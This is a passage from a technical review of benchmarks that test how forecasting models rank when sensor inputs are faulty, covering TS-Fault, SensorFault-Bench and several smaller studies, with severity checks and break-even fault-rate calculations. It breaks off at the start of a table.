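The regime-change mode represents a change in the system as well as a sensor fault. One of Zhao and colleagues' examples is a power grid that enters emergency operation while its monitoring system loses readings. In a real emergency, the changed load would continue into the forecast period, and a model that predicted this would be right. TS-Fault compares the forecast with the original data for that period, in which the emergency never happened, so it penalises a model for adapting to the change.

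The scoring would be correct if the process had only appeared to change because of the sensors. A drifting sensor can add a false slope, and a faulty clock can stretch a daily cycle. But a single fault would rarely do both while also changing the spread of the readings and losing data around the switch.

Cascades have a similar problem. As Zhao and colleagues describe them, the first sensor's error changes the actual state of the dependent channels, and therefore their future values. SensorFault-Bench leaves out such cases for this reason.

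The low scores of foundation models and transformers under regime changes may therefore partly reflect a useful ability to adjust quickly to a new level or trend. This ability will improve forecasts when the change is real but worsen them when it is false. TS-Fault tests only false changes, so a fair comparison would also need real regime changes, with forecasts scored against what happened next.

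Zhao, Xu and Xue, three of the TS-Fault researchers, have since argued in *Time Series Forecasting Benchmarks Need Scenario-Grounded Stress Testing* (2026) that a benchmark should vary process changes and missing observations independently, so that the effect of each can be measured. The TS-Fault results for regime changes combine the two, so it is unclear how much of the damage comes from the false trend and how much from the gaps.

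### Training and the recurrent networks

All trained neural networks in TS-Fault used the same training settings, with at most 10 passes through the training data, a learning rate of 0.0001, and an early stop after three passes without improvement. These settings may suit some designs better than others. Zhao and colleagues argue that more tuning is unlikely to reverse the results because robustness depends on the type of model. Their argument is plausible for the gap between the GRU and the transformers, which is about a hundredfold. It is less convincing for smaller differences, since versions of PatchTST with almost the same clean error differed greatly under faults in SensorFault-Bench.

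The recurrent networks are also robust but have weak clean accuracy. The LSTM's clean error of 0.733 is 39% higher than iTransformer's. *SegRNN* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2023) found that plain recurrent networks did about as badly as random forecasts on ETTh1 once the horizon reached 64 steps, and TS-Fault uses 96. If a network has learned little from its input, its forecasts will also change little when that input is wrong.

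Lin and colleagues improved on a plain GRU by feeding it whole segments of the series instead of single readings and having it forecast all future segments in parallel, which reduced the mean squared error by 75%. However, their model also subtracts the last reading from the input and adds it back to the forecast. An error of 5 standard deviations in that reading would shift the whole forecast by 5 standard deviations, apart from any change in the network's own output. The improved GRU could therefore lose the stability that put the plain GRU first in TS-Fault, though neither study tested this.

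### Replies on validity

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they constructed their faults rather than taking them from incident records. They argue that each fault mode is based on documented failures, and that a simulated fault is valid if it has the same structure as a real one. In their position paper, they add that real failures are too rare to test every condition, and that developers of self-driving cars routinely use simulated scenarios for the same reason. They even call a well-built simulation more valid than a historical record whose causes are unknown.

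This is a good argument for simulating faults, including combinations nobody has recorded yet. But structure alone doesn't determine how large a fault should be, and a fault's effect on model rankings depends heavily on its size. According to the position paper, matching the scenarios to documented failures is an open problem.

Zhao and colleagues also defend their choice of weights, which determine where faults go and how difficulty is measured. They argue that the correlation under regime changes is so close to zero that no other weights would plausibly restore the clean ranking. That may be true for faults of the same size, but the results for time-warped shocks suggest that much smaller faults would restore it.

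TS-Fault also addresses the concern that developers will tune models to the published fault settings, proposing to keep some combinations of settings secret and test on those. This would prevent the simplest kind of tuning, but a model could still specialise in the four published fault modes.

Zhao and colleagues note that the broad order of the models is similar on all six datasets. This is evidence that the order is not an accident of one dataset, although four of the six contain the same seven kinds of transformer reading. They leave finance, traffic and clinical data, and large-scale checks against field records, to future work.

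## Other experiments with faulty forecasting inputs

Smaller studies also find misranking, though not in every case. In the clearest examples, the best model on clean data gets much of its lead from extra inputs, such as weather forecasts or neighbouring sensors, and falls behind when those inputs fail.

### A benchmark with only relative scores

Windmann, Boschmann and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Robustness*, compared nine neural networks on six datasets, including ETTh1 and records from a water treatment plant. They applied ten disturbances to 10% of the sensors. Among them were drift, noise, outliers, missing data and sampling that was temporarily too fast or too slow. The score for one disturbance d is

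R_d = average over windows and severities of (clean error / error under d)

with a tiny constant added to both errors to avoid division by zero. A score of 1 means no effect, and a score near 0 means failure. The overall robustness score is the product of all the R_d, so a model that scores 0.9 on each of ten disturbances gets 0.35.

| Model | Clean test error | Robustness score |
|---|---|---|
| DLinear | 0.259 | 0.28 |
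| Informer, a transformer | 0.355 | 0.47 |
| Standard transformer | 0.358 | 0.47 |
| RIMs, a modular recurrent network | 0.387 | 0.59 |
| MLP | 0.392 | 0.46 |
| TCN | 0.436 | 0.45 |
| GRU | 0.462 | 0.59 |
| LSTM | 0.502 | 0.64 |
| Mamba, a state-space model | 0.718 | 0.52 |

DLinear is the most accurate model and has the lowest robustness score. Across the nine models, the rank correlation between accuracy and robustness is −0.58, close to the −0.54 that Zhao and colleagues found in TS-Fault. The robustness score is an average of inverted degradation ratios, so both correlations may be partly spurious.

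The definition also averages the ratios calculated for each window, which penalises a model for the windows it forecasts best. Suppose a model has errors of 0.01 and 1 in two windows, and a fault adds 0.1 to each. The ratios of clean to faulty error are 0.09 and 0.91, which average 0.5, although the total error only rises from 1.01 to 1.21.

Windmann and colleagues did not publish errors under faults in this study, so it is unknown whether DLinear lost its lead. The LSTM's clean error is 1.94 times DLinear's, so faults would have to multiply DLinear's error by a factor 1.94 times as large as the LSTM's for the two errors to be equal. If all ten disturbances were equally harmful, the scores would correspond to an error increase of about 14% for DLinear and 5% for the LSTM, which would leave DLinear far ahead. This conversion is rough, and a single severe fault could still reverse the order.

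The LSTM's high score also looks less impressive because its error without faults almost doubled, from 0.258 in the validation period to 0.502 in the test period, while DLinear's rose by 19%.

Missing data harmed forecasts the most overall. On the water treatment data, sampling that was too fast or too slow did not harm DLinear, but outliers did. For any single disturbance, the differences between models were modest compared with those between datasets.

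### When the extra inputs fail

In solar forecasting, the most important input is often a weather forecast. Chen, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *Robustness of Deep Learning Models for PV Power Forecasting*, gave six models 72 hours of history and a weather forecast for the next 24 hours, and had them predict hourly power over the same 24 hours. The power data came from a simulated 1 kW plant at 100 sites in five US climate zones. Only the weather forecast was wrong, so these are input errors but not sensor faults.

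Chen and colleagues based the errors on archived forecasts from HRRR, an American weather model. The standard deviation of the error in forecast sunlight is

s × (1 + α(1 − K)) × clear-sky sunlight

where s is the noise strength, K is actual sunlight as a fraction of clear-sky sunlight, and α makes errors larger under cloud. If s = 0.1 and α = 1, and clouds halve a clear-sky value of 800 W/m², the typical error is 120 W/m². Errors in consecutive hours have a correlation of ρ, because a forecast that is too sunny at noon is usually still too sunny at one o'clock.

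With perfect weather forecasts, the best model was LightGBM, which combines many decision trees. Its normalised root mean squared error was below 0.03 in four of the five zones. At s = 0.3, its average error was 0.272, and the GRU and PatchTST had overtaken it. The point at which they did so varied:

- In the humid subtropical zone, with uncorrelated errors, PatchTST overtook LightGBM at s ≈ 0.06.
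- In the High Plains, with ρ = 0.7, the GRU overtook it only at s = 0.19.
- Also in the High Plains at ρ = 0.7, the MLP and N-HITS, another neural network, never overtook it in the tested range.

All models are scored against the same power values, so dividing by clean error did not cause this change of winner. But the clean test is unusually artificial. The simulated power is calculated from the weather data, so a model given tomorrow's weather only has to learn the conversion. Although wind turbines often run with healthy sensors, solar operators never have a perfect weather forecast, so LightGBM's clean rank applies to a situation that does not occur in practice.

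Chen and colleagues do not clearly state whether they retrained the models at each noise level. They report that strong noise reduced the weather forecast's share of influence on the predictions by a median of 39.1 percentage points. This would be easier to explain if the models had been trained on noisy forecasts and had learned to rely on them less. In that case, the results would show which model adapts best to a known level of error, not how well a model trained on clean data performs under an unexpected fault. The main experiments also used only one random seed.

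Hu and Ai (2026), in *Exogenous Dropout*, tested a similar dependence on *covariates*, extra series that help to forecast a target. Their three tasks were electricity prices in five markets, the water level of a Chilean reservoir, and a weather series from Jena, Germany. The models forecast 24 steps from the previous 168. At test time, Hu and Ai corrupted all the covariates at once by adding noise as large as each covariate's normal variation, shifting them by 3 to 24 steps, or setting them to zero.

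PatchTST used only the target's history, which stayed intact, so its error never changed. The table shows how much higher or lower two other models' errors were than PatchTST's. DAG is a network that learns correlations over time and between channels.

| Task | Model | Clean | Noise | Time shift | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity prices | DAG | −27.5% | +32.2% | +24.8% | +23.7% |
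| Electricity prices | TimeXer | −17.9% | +34.3% | +19.0% | +27.5% |
| Reservoir level | DAG | −19.7% | −13.4% | −15.4% | −8.4% |
| Reservoir level | TimeXer | −21.1% | +15.7% | +7.8% | +14.2% |
| Weather | DAG | −43.8% | −10.3% | −19.3% | −14.5% |
| Weather | TimeXer | +9.3% | +45.9% | +31.9% | +42.7% |

For electricity prices, DAG was the best of six models on clean data and PatchTST was fourth, but PatchTST was best under all three faults. For the reservoir, TimeXer had the lowest error on clean data but higher error than DAG under every fault. Choosing DAG instead would have raised the clean error by less than 2%.

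On the weather data, DAG ranked first throughout. Noise raised DAG's error by 60% and did not change PatchTST's, but DAG's error was still 10% lower. A ranking by relative degradation would have put PatchTST first.

The covariates for the price task, such as forecasts of electricity demand, are available a day ahead in practice. For the other two tasks, Hu and Ai gave the models the covariates' recorded future values. As in the solar study, this makes the clean test too favourable to models that use covariates.

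Neighbouring sensors are another kind of extra input. In *Latent Channel Completion for Forecasting in Sensor Networks with Failed Detectors*, Shabanpour, Khademi and colleagues (2026) compared SOFTS, which combines information from all channels, with PatchTST, which forecasts each channel from its own past. They used five-minute traffic counts from three networks of Californian road detectors. Half of the detectors in each network never fail, and only forecasts for those detectors are scored. Shabanpour and colleagues switched off some or all of the other half for the whole input window and replaced the missing readings with the training mean.

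The table shows how much lower SOFTS's error was than PatchTST's in four-hour forecasts.

| Network | All detectors working | 40% of the network dark | 50% dark |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEMS03 | 42.9% | 8.6% | −7.4% |
| PEMS04 | 62.8% | 45.6% | 35.8% |
| PEMS08 | 39.2% | 30.2% | 29.1% |

The winner changed only on PEMS03, and only after more than 40% of the sensors had failed. On PEMS04, SOFTS's error rose by 73%, but it stayed ahead because its lead on clean data was so large. When half the sensors on PEMS03 had failed, SOFTS was 8.6% worse than PatchTST at a forecast horizon of one hour, 3.3% better at two hours and 7.4% worse at four. This irregular pattern, from only two training runs per setting, suggests that the two models are roughly equal under this fault.

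The reversal also depends on how the system fills in missing readings. When Shabanpour and colleagues estimated them from the working detectors by linear regression, SOFTS's error on PEMS03 fell by 38.5%. With half the detectors still not reporting, SOFTS's error would again be about 34% lower than PatchTST's.

Neither this study nor Hu and Ai's could have found any harm to PatchTST, because the faults were never in the series it uses as input. If a scored detector failed, PatchTST would have only a flat line to forecast from, while SOFTS could still use the neighbouring detectors. In SensorFault-Bench, Windmann and colleagues found that spikes in PatchTST's own input do harm its forecasts.

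### Faults in the target's own history

Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SACQ*, put faults into the series being forecast, and the model that was most accurate on clean inputs was also most accurate on faulty ones. They used TSRBench, a test that adds spikes and level shifts to the input at severities from 0 to 5 and leaves the target unchanged. They compared PatchTST with two variants. PatchLGA changes the attention mechanism, and PatchSACQ, their own model, changes the final stage that turns the encoded history into a forecast. The errors below are averages over horizons of 96 to 720 steps.

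| Dataset | Severity | PatchSACQ | PatchLGA | PatchTST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTm1 | 0 | 0.346 | 0.351 | 0.353 |
| ETTm1 | 5 | 0.733 | 0.734 | 0.839 |
| ETTm2 | 0 | 0.251 | 0.257 | 0.256 |
| ETTm2 | 5 | 0.367 | 0.421 | 0.431 |
| Weather | 0 | 0.223 | 0.227 | 0.225 |
| Weather | 5 | 0.287 | 0.454 | 0.491 |

PatchLGA and PatchTST swapped ranks on ETTm2 and Weather, but their clean errors there differed by at most 0.002. On Weather, PatchTST's error was less than 1% above PatchSACQ's on clean data but 71% above it at severity 5. The clean ranking of these two models was correct, but a user could easily have treated them as equal and chosen the simpler one.

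This is weak evidence that rankings on clean data generally hold when inputs are faulty, because Cheng and colleagues designed PatchSACQ to cope with corrupted inputs and the three models are closely related. Rankings might change more between different types of model.

An older experiment put the faults in the training data. Halvari, Nurminen and Mikkonen (2021), in *Robustness of AutoML for Time Series Forecasting in Sensor Networks*, tested three systems that build a forecasting model with little human input: Intel's Analytics Zoo, Microsoft's Azure AutoML and Facebook's Prophet. Each system forecast the last 20% of a temperature record from Montreal. They set one fifth of the training data to a constant value and moved this stretch from the beginning of that data (level 1) to the end (level 5).

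On clean data, Analytics Zoo had the lowest mean absolute error, narrowly ahead of Azure and Prophet. Its forecasts became clearly worse at level 2, Prophet's at level 4 and Azure's at level 5, so Analytics Zoo lost its lead when the fault was near the middle of the record. At level 5, however, only Analytics Zoo still gave reasonable forecasts.

The results also varied between runs. At level 5, Analytics Zoo's error was between 4.8 and 6.0 in four of five runs and 21.5 in the other, compared with 4.0 to 4.1 on clean data. A single run could therefore have given a misleading ranking.

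### Comparing the studies

| Study | Fault | Did the best clean model lose its lead? |
|---|---|---|
| Windmann and colleagues, 2025 | Ten sensor disturbances | Unknown, only relative scores |
| Chen and colleagues | Errors in weather forecasts | Yes, above a certain noise level |
| Hu and Ai | Noisy, shifted or missing covariates | Yes on prices and reservoir level, no on weather |
| Shabanpour and colleagues | Half of the detectors dark | Yes on one network of three, at two of three horizons |
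| Cheng and colleagues | Spikes and level shifts | No |
| Halvari and colleagues | Frozen stretch in the training data | Yes, for some positions of the fault |

These results cannot be combined into a rate of misranking because the studies have no common scale of severity. For example, there is no way to say whether noise in every covariate is a more severe fault than the loss of half a road network. Zhao and colleagues argue in their position paper that there is still no established method for testing faults that are structured over time or across channels.

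The measures also differ. *SynTSBench* (2025) tests twelve forecasters on synthetic signals and reports the effect of anomalies as the increase in error divided by clean error, a relative measure like the score in *Quantifying Robustness*.

PatchTST appears in four of the six studies in the table. In the solar study, it receives the corrupted weather forecast, and in Cheng and colleagues' test, the faults corrupt the series it forecasts. In the other two, the faults cannot reach its inputs. Its rank under faults therefore depends as much on the design of each test as on the model.

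The choice of experiments is probably biased too. Hu and Ai, Shabanpour and colleagues, and Cheng and colleagues each used their tests to support a remedy for faulty inputs, so they had reason to choose conditions in which standard models do badly. The share of "yes" answers in the table may well be higher than the share of real deployments in which the model that forecasts best on clean inputs would no longer be the best.

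## How far the disagreement depends on the test

In SensorFault-Bench, the model with the lowest clean error also has the lowest error during faults in the worst scenario on only one of the four datasets. When mild faults are given more weight, the model with the lowest clean error also has the lowest error during faults on three. Windmann and colleagues repeated the comparison with new random draws, newly trained models and different fault rules. The top-ranked models mostly stayed the same, but the order below them often changed.

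### Milder faults

By default, all severities between 0 and 1 are equally likely, so the mean severity is 1/2. Windmann and colleagues retested the same trained models with severities s drawn from the density 2(1 − s), which favours mild faults. This lowers the mean severity to 1/3 and the share of faults with a severity above 0.8 from 20% to 4%, but doesn't change the strongest possible fault.

| Dataset | Lowest clean error | Lowest worst-scenario error, default | Lowest worst-scenario error, milder faults |
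|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing air quality | GRU | GRU | GRU |
| Penmanshiel turbine | ModernTCN | GRU | ModernTCN |
| ETTh1 | PatchTST | DLinear | DLinear |
| Traffic | PatchTST | ModernTCN | PatchTST |

The rest of the ranking also moves towards the clean order. The published scores give these rank correlations between clean error and worst-scenario error for the seven models:

| Dataset | Default | Milder faults |
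|---|---|---|
| Beijing air quality | 0.11 | 0.46 |
| Penmanshiel turbine | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| ETTh1 | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| Traffic | 0.71 | 0.89 |

Milder faults add less error but don't change the clean error, so differences in clean accuracy affect the ranking more. The effect is easy to follow on Traffic because MissingData is the worst scenario there for both leading models under either weighting.

| | PatchTST | ModernTCN | PatchTST's advantage |
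|---|---|---|---|
| Clean error | 0.453 | 0.575 | 0.122 |
| Error increase, default | 0.306 | 0.153 | −0.153 |
| Worst-scenario error, default | 0.759 | 0.728 | −0.031 |
| Error increase, milder faults | 0.171 | 0.091 | −0.080 |
| Worst-scenario error, milder faults | 0.624 | 0.666 | 0.042 |

Both the default and the milder faults reduce PatchTST's accuracy more than ModernTCN's. With the default faults, the difference is larger than PatchTST's lead of 0.122 on clean data, so ModernTCN ranks higher. With milder faults, it is smaller than that lead, and PatchTST stays ahead.

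The mean severity falls by a third, but the two error increases fall by 44% and 41%. Damage often grows faster than severity. For the last-value forecaster on the turbine data, the expected damage from Noise grows roughly with s³, because the noise variance is s² and the chance that the fault hits the power channel is roughly proportional to s. The average of s³ falls from 1/4 to 1/10. Under the exact channel rule, the error increase should drop from 0.126 to 0.051, and the measured drop is from 0.125 to 0.046.

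The change of winner is much less secure on the turbine data, where ModernTCN leads the GRU by only about 0.001 when the faults are milder. On ETTh1, DLinear stays ahead of PatchTST, but its lead shrinks from 0.018 to 0.008.

The models with the lowest relative degradation are the same on all four datasets, but the disagreement between clean and fault-time error may be less stable. If milder faults halved every model's error increase, G, the order by degradation, 1 + G / MSE_c, would not change, because every G / MSE_c would also halve. The order by fault-time error would still move towards the clean order.

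The road-detector study by Shabanpour and colleagues also suggests that severity matters, because the ranking reversed on only one network, and only when more than 40% of its sensors failed. Zhao and colleagues instead distinguish faults by type. In TS-Fault, the clean ranking held under what they call observation-level faults but broke down under mechanism-level ones. The mechanism-level faults also raised errors far more, so these results don't separate the effect of type from that of severity. A statement that clean error misranks models is therefore incomplete without the type and strength of the faults. Neither severity distribution in SensorFault-Bench is an estimate of how strong faults are in practice, so the benchmark can't be used to tell which of the two tables of winners applies to a real site.

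### Confidence intervals

Windmann and colleagues estimated sampling uncertainty with a bootstrap. They repeatedly resampled the 10,000 scored windows, recalculated the errors each time, and took the middle 95% of the results as the interval. The table gives these intervals for the best two models on each measure.

| Dataset | Clean error | Worst-scenario fault-time error |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing air quality | GRU 0.281 (0.263 to 0.301), ModernTCN 0.301 (0.282 to 0.322) | GRU 0.352 (0.335 to 0.377), TSMixer 0.414 (0.390 to 0.442) |
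| Penmanshiel turbine | ModernTCN 0.336 (0.324 to 0.346), DLinear 0.340 (0.329 to 0.351) | GRU 0.368 (0.357 to 0.378), ModernTCN 0.397 (0.384 to 0.409) |
| ETTh1 | PatchTST 0.431 (0.428 to 0.435), DLinear 0.438 (0.434 to 0.442) | DLinear 0.548 (0.542 to 0.553), TSMixer 0.555 (0.551 to 0.560) |
| Traffic | PatchTST 0.453 (0.450 to 0.456), ModernTCN 0.575 (0.572 to 0.578) | ModernTCN 0.728 (0.723 to 0.732), PatchTST 0.759 (0.751 to 0.767) |

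Traffic is the only dataset where the ranking reverses and both leads are clear. PatchTST is well ahead on clean data, and ModernTCN is ahead under faults, with no overlap between their results in either case. But PatchTST leads again when the faults are milder.

On the turbine data, the GRU clearly has the lowest error under faults, while the top clean models are too close to separate. The GRU's clean error of 0.346 is only 3% above ModernTCN's, so either model would have been a reasonable choice on clean data. On ETTh1, the intervals overlap on both measures. PatchTST's clean error is less than 2% below DLinear's, and its worst-scenario error is about 3% above DLinear's, so the reversal matters little in practice.

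One model may be better than another even if their intervals overlap. All models forecast the same windows, and a hard window tends to raise every model's error. An interval for the difference between two models' errors would remove much of this shared variation, so it would usually be narrower.

The intervals are also too narrow because they treat the scored windows as independent, although neighbouring windows share most of their readings. The Traffic test period lasts about 146 days, which fits only about 36 non-overlapping 96-hour forecasts. PatchTST's lead on clean data is large enough that it would probably hold in another season, but ModernTCN's 4% lead under faults is less certain.

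### New windows and new faults

A bootstrap reuses the faults from the original run, so Windmann and colleagues tested the effect of new ones by drawing the windows, severities and affected channels four more times for the same trained models. On Traffic, all seven models kept their ranks in all five runs, whether ranked by degradation or by worst-scenario error. The ranking by worst-scenario error on the Beijing data was the least stable, and its lowest rank correlation between any two runs was 0.857.

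The mean change in worst-scenario error was small, at most 0.016 on any dataset, and the largest change for a single model was 0.049. The model with the lowest clean error changed only on the turbine data, where DLinear and ModernTCN swapped places.

The worst fault for each model was less consistent across reruns. In at least one rerun on the Beijing data, three of the seven models had a different worst fault from the original run. For two of them, the new worst fault was in the same group as the old one; for example, one kind of wrong value replaced another. If two faults do almost equal damage to a model, a new random draw can easily change which is worse.

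### Retraining the models

Windmann and colleagues also repeated the hyperparameter search and training with two more random seeds. They retrained five models and kept Chronos-2 and the naive forecaster fixed. The leader stayed the same with every seed in all 12 combinations of four datasets and three measures (clean error, worst-scenario degradation and worst-scenario error). This is good evidence that the reversals in the default test don't come from one lucky training run.

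On Traffic, the reversal was larger with the other two seeds: ModernTCN's lead over PatchTST in worst-scenario error rose from 0.031 with the original seed to 0.089 and 0.053. On ETTh1, DLinear's lead over the next model varied between 0.003 and 0.007, so its first place depends on very small differences.

Lower ranks changed much more. PatchTST on the Beijing data is the extreme case, but TSMixer on the turbine data also moved a long way:

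| Seed | Clean error | Worst-scenario error | Rank by worst-scenario error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 0.353 | 0.443 | 5 |
| 1001 | 0.359 | 0.405 | 2 |
| 1002 | 0.351 | 0.516 | 7 |

Of these three versions, the one with the lowest clean error did worst under faults. A single training run would have misrepresented TSMixer's rank among the seven models.

Retraining with a different seed can also change the overall agreement as much as changing the severity distribution does. On ETTh1, the rank correlation between clean and worst-scenario error was 0.64 with the original seed, 0.93 with the second and about 0.69 with the third. The Beijing correlation stayed low, between 0.04 and 0.21. With only seven models, the correlation can change a lot when a few closely ranked models swap places.

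Windmann and colleagues tested the milder faults only on models from the original seed. A rough estimate for the other two seeds assumes that milder faults would cut each model's error increase by the same percentage as with the original seed. PatchTST would then still lead on Traffic, by about 0.01 with one seed and 0.03 with the other, but the GRU would stay ahead of ModernTCN on the turbine data, by about 0.004 and 0.005. Agreement would drop from three of the four datasets to two. The move towards the clean ranking is therefore better supported than the exact number of datasets on which the winners agree.

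### The number of faulty channels and the direction of faults

Stronger faults normally affect more channels, up to half of them. Windmann and colleagues also tested faults that affected a fixed share of channels at every severity, first a quarter and then half. MissingData stayed the same because it always affects all channels. On every dataset, the average worst-scenario error across models fell when the share was a quarter and rose when it was half.

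The fall occurs because the default rule applies the strongest faults to the most channels, even though its average share of channels is also roughly a quarter. For the last-value forecaster under Noise, the average damage under the default is roughly the mean of s² × s/2, which is 1/8. With a fixed quarter of the channels, it is the mean of s² × 1/4, or 1/12. With half of them, it is 1/6.

These changes had little effect on the order of the models by worst-scenario error on the Beijing and turbine data, where the rank correlation with the default order was at least 0.96. On Traffic, the order stayed the same when a quarter of the channels were faulty, but the correlation fell to 0.857 when half were. With half faulty, the worst scenario for five of the seven Traffic models also changed from MissingData to StuckSensor, which now froze 431 channels even at low severity. On ETTh1, the order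 changed most when a quarter of the channels were faulty.

The published summary of this test includes correlations and average changes but not which models newly ranked first. The summary therefore doesn't show whether the models that lose first place under the default faults would still lose it.

The direction of the faults mattered even less. Drift and Spike always push readings upwards, so Windmann and colleagues also tried downward versions of the same size, in the same channels and at the same hours. The ranking by worst-scenario error did not change on any of the four datasets. The ranking by degradation changed only on the turbine data, where the second and third models swapped places.

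This was a fairly easy test to pass, because Drift was originally the worst scenario in only three of the 28 combinations of model and dataset, and Spike in none. Flipping a fault's direction could change the other 25 scores only by making that fault worse than the existing worst one, and it never did. The result shows that the upward direction doesn't cause the reversals, although one direction may do more damage to an individual model. Chronos-2's error on the turbine data, for example, rose from 0.466 to 0.479 with downward Drift.

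TimeCompress is another questionable design choice, because at high severity it mostly repeats the last reading. It was never the worst scenario for any of the seven models on any dataset or training seed, so removing it would leave every worst-scenario score unchanged. Windmann and colleagues also tried replacing it with a gentler distortion that speeds up one part of a stretch and slows down another, without running past the end of the stretch. These scores did not change.

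### The average fault instead of the worst

The benchmark takes the largest error across eight scenarios. Windmann and colleagues also calculated the mean of the eight errors, which gives every type of fault the same weight.

| Dataset | Lowest mean error under faults | Clean winner's mean error | Rank correlation of mean error with clean error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing air quality | GRU, 0.316 | GRU, 0.316 | 0.50 |
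| Penmanshiel turbine | GRU, 0.355 | ModernTCN, 0.360 | 0.86 |
| ETTh1 | DLinear, 0.490 | PatchTST, 0.501 | 0.93 |
| Traffic | PatchTST, 0.587 | PatchTST, 0.587 | 0.85 |

The model with the lowest clean error now also has the lowest error under faults on two datasets instead of one, and on the other two it trails the best model by 1% to 2%. On every dataset, the correlation with clean error is also higher than it is for the worst scenario.

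Averaging over fault scenarios, like testing with milder faults, reduces the measured error increase because many scenarios add little error. On Traffic, the mean increase is 0.134 for PatchTST and 0.064 for ModernTCN, a difference of 0.070, which is too small to cancel PatchTST's clean lead of 0.122. ModernTCN's advantage depends on the most damaging fault and disappears when milder types of fault count equally.

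Relative degradation is again more stable. On three datasets, the model with the lowest mean degradation also has the lowest worst-scenario degradation. The leader changes only on Traffic, from DLinear to the GRU.

The mean isn't more realistic than the maximum just because it shows better agreement. At a site where long gaps are the main problem, the MissingData result for Traffic is more relevant than the average.

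### Simulated and recorded faults

All these checks use simulated faults of standard strengths, but the published magnitudes of real faults can vary widely. For constant errors in aerospace sensors, Windmann and colleagues cite magnitudes from 1.2% to 60% of the nominal value. A ranking that changes when the mean severity falls from 1/2 to 1/3 could easily differ between two sites with faults in this range.

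None of the checks changed the strongest settings or the rules for when a fault starts and how long it lasts. Gaps that continue up to the forecast are therefore rare in every version of the test. During a real outage, a model that depends heavily on the latest readings might lose far more accuracy than it does in the benchmark. Conversely, the benchmark's Noise fault lasts the whole 96-hour input, while the noise that Sharma and colleagues injected into sensor records lasted from under 15 minutes to over six hours.

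The benchmark also injects one fault at a time. Two simultaneous faults will often do more damage than either alone, so sensitivity would influence the ranking more and clean accuracy less. Real faults can also disturb many sensors through a shared cause. In one case that Windmann and colleagues cite, low battery voltage disturbed every temperature sensor of one type on a buoy. Except for MissingData, the benchmark's faults affect at most about half of the channels, chosen at random.

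Simulated faults are also equally likely in periods that are easy or hard to forecast, whereas real faults can depend on conditions. Ice, for example, forms on an anemometer in particular weather. Shabanpour and colleagues point out that detector outages may likewise coincide with traffic that is hard to forecast. A model's average clean error would then be a poor guide to the error it would have made in those periods if the sensors had worked. Because they simulated failures at random, they propose testing next with recorded outage logs.

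Windmann and colleagues call for field studies that compare model rankings under simulated and recorded faults. No such study seems to exist yet for forecasting models, so it is unknown whether the rankings in these benchmarks would hold under real sensor failures.

The closest evidence comes from other tasks. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) compares image models on artificially damaged pictures and on ACDC, a set of real images taken in adverse conditions. Performance on the two was strongly correlated, even more so when the artificial score used the worst corruption instead of the average. This is encouraging for simulated tests in general, but models that are better overall may score well on both sets, so a high correlation doesn't show that artificial damage correctly predicts when the best model on clean data will stop being the best. Taori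 and colleagues had earlier found a much weaker link between artificial and natural changes in image classification.

*Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (2026) is closer to industrial sensors, although it tests anomaly detectors, which raise alarms rather than forecast. It ranks 11 detectors on a simulator and on a real plant. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.745 when detectors were scored by a standard measure of how well they separate normal from abnormal data. Under a very strict alarm limit, about 22% of detector pairs were in opposite orders on the two systems. The simulator and the plant represent different processes, so these changes can't all come from the difference between simulation and reality.

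Researchers could make a similar comparison for forecasters without knowing what the broken sensor should have read. If the fault affected only an input and the target meter kept working, they could measure each model's error directly and compare the resulting ranking with the one from the simulation. They would need many separate fault episodes, because forecasts from a single long outage, however many there are, show only how the models handled that outage.

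## Choosing a model before deployment

When one model is more accurate on clean inputs and another is more accurate under faults, the better choice depends partly on how often faults occur. If the aim is to minimise average error, a short calculation gives the fault rate above which the second model is the better choice.

### The break-even fault share

Suppose that a share q of a model's forecasts uses faulty input. The expected error is

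(1 − q) MSE_c + q MSE_p = MSE_c + qG

Let model A have the lower clean error and model B the lower fault-time error. Their expected errors are equal at the break-even share

q* = (MSE_c(B) − MSE_c(A)) / (G_A − G_B)

The numerator is A's lead on clean data, and the denominator is that lead plus B's lead under the fault. If the two leads are equal, the break-even value q* is 50%. Below q*, model A has the lower average error.

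In the earlier example with two sensors, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 gave a clean error of 0.009, and equal weights gave 0.025. When an offset of 1 was equally likely to hit either sensor, the error was 0.419 with the unequal weights and 0.275 with equal weights. The break-even share is therefore 0.016 / (0.016 + 0.144), or 10%. That share drops to 2.9% if only the better sensor ever fails, and equal weights are never better if only the other one fails, so a fault rate is of little use here without knowing which sensor fails.

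The same calculation works for SensorFault-Bench. The break-even shares below are calculated from Windmann and colleagues' rounded errors, as they did not publish the shares themselves. Each row compares the model with the lowest clean error to the one with the lowest worst-scenario error, under the fault that is worst for the first model.

| Dataset | Models | First training run | Second run | Third run |
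|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | PatchTST and DLinear | 28% | at most 79% | at most 29% |
| Penmanshiel turbine | ModernTCN and GRU | at most 26% | at most 13% | at most 15% |
| Traffic | PatchTST and ModernTCN | 80% | at most 59% | at most 71% |

Some entries are upper limits because the two models may have different worst faults. On the turbine data, ModernTCN's worst fault is Noise and the GRU's is Drift. The GRU's error under Noise can't exceed its worst-scenario error of 0.368, but it may be lower, which would put the break-even below 26%.

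On Traffic, PatchTST is the better choice on average unless faults affect well over half of all forecasts. The ETTh1 figure is unstable, but this matters little because both leads are tiny.

These shares also assume that only the clean winner's worst fault occurs. If all eight faults were equally common, the break-even share in the first training run would rise to 39% on ETTh1 and 67% on the turbine data. On Traffic, PatchTST would stay ahead at any share.

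The break-even share falls sharply as faults become more severe. In TS-Fault, by Zhao and colleagues, N-BEATS has the lowest average clean error and the GRU has the lowest average error under faults. The two break even when faults are present about 1.1% of the time. For TimesFM and the GRU, the share is 0.1%, or roughly nine hours a year. An operator who expects faults this severe, even rarely, should not choose a model by clean error.

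An estimate of q should count affected forecasts rather than hours of sensor failure. A 48-hour outage once a month takes up 6.7% of the hours, but with a 96-hour input window and hourly forecasts, it affects 143 of about 720 forecasts, or 20%.

### When average error is the wrong criterion

In an average, small gains on many forecasts can outweigh a few very large errors. Suppose model A misses by 0.1 standard deviations when the sensors work and by 2 in the 5% of forecasts with a fault, while model B always misses by 0.5. Model A has the lower average error, 0.195 compared with 0.5, although its error during a fault is four times as large as model B's.

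| | Model A | Model B |
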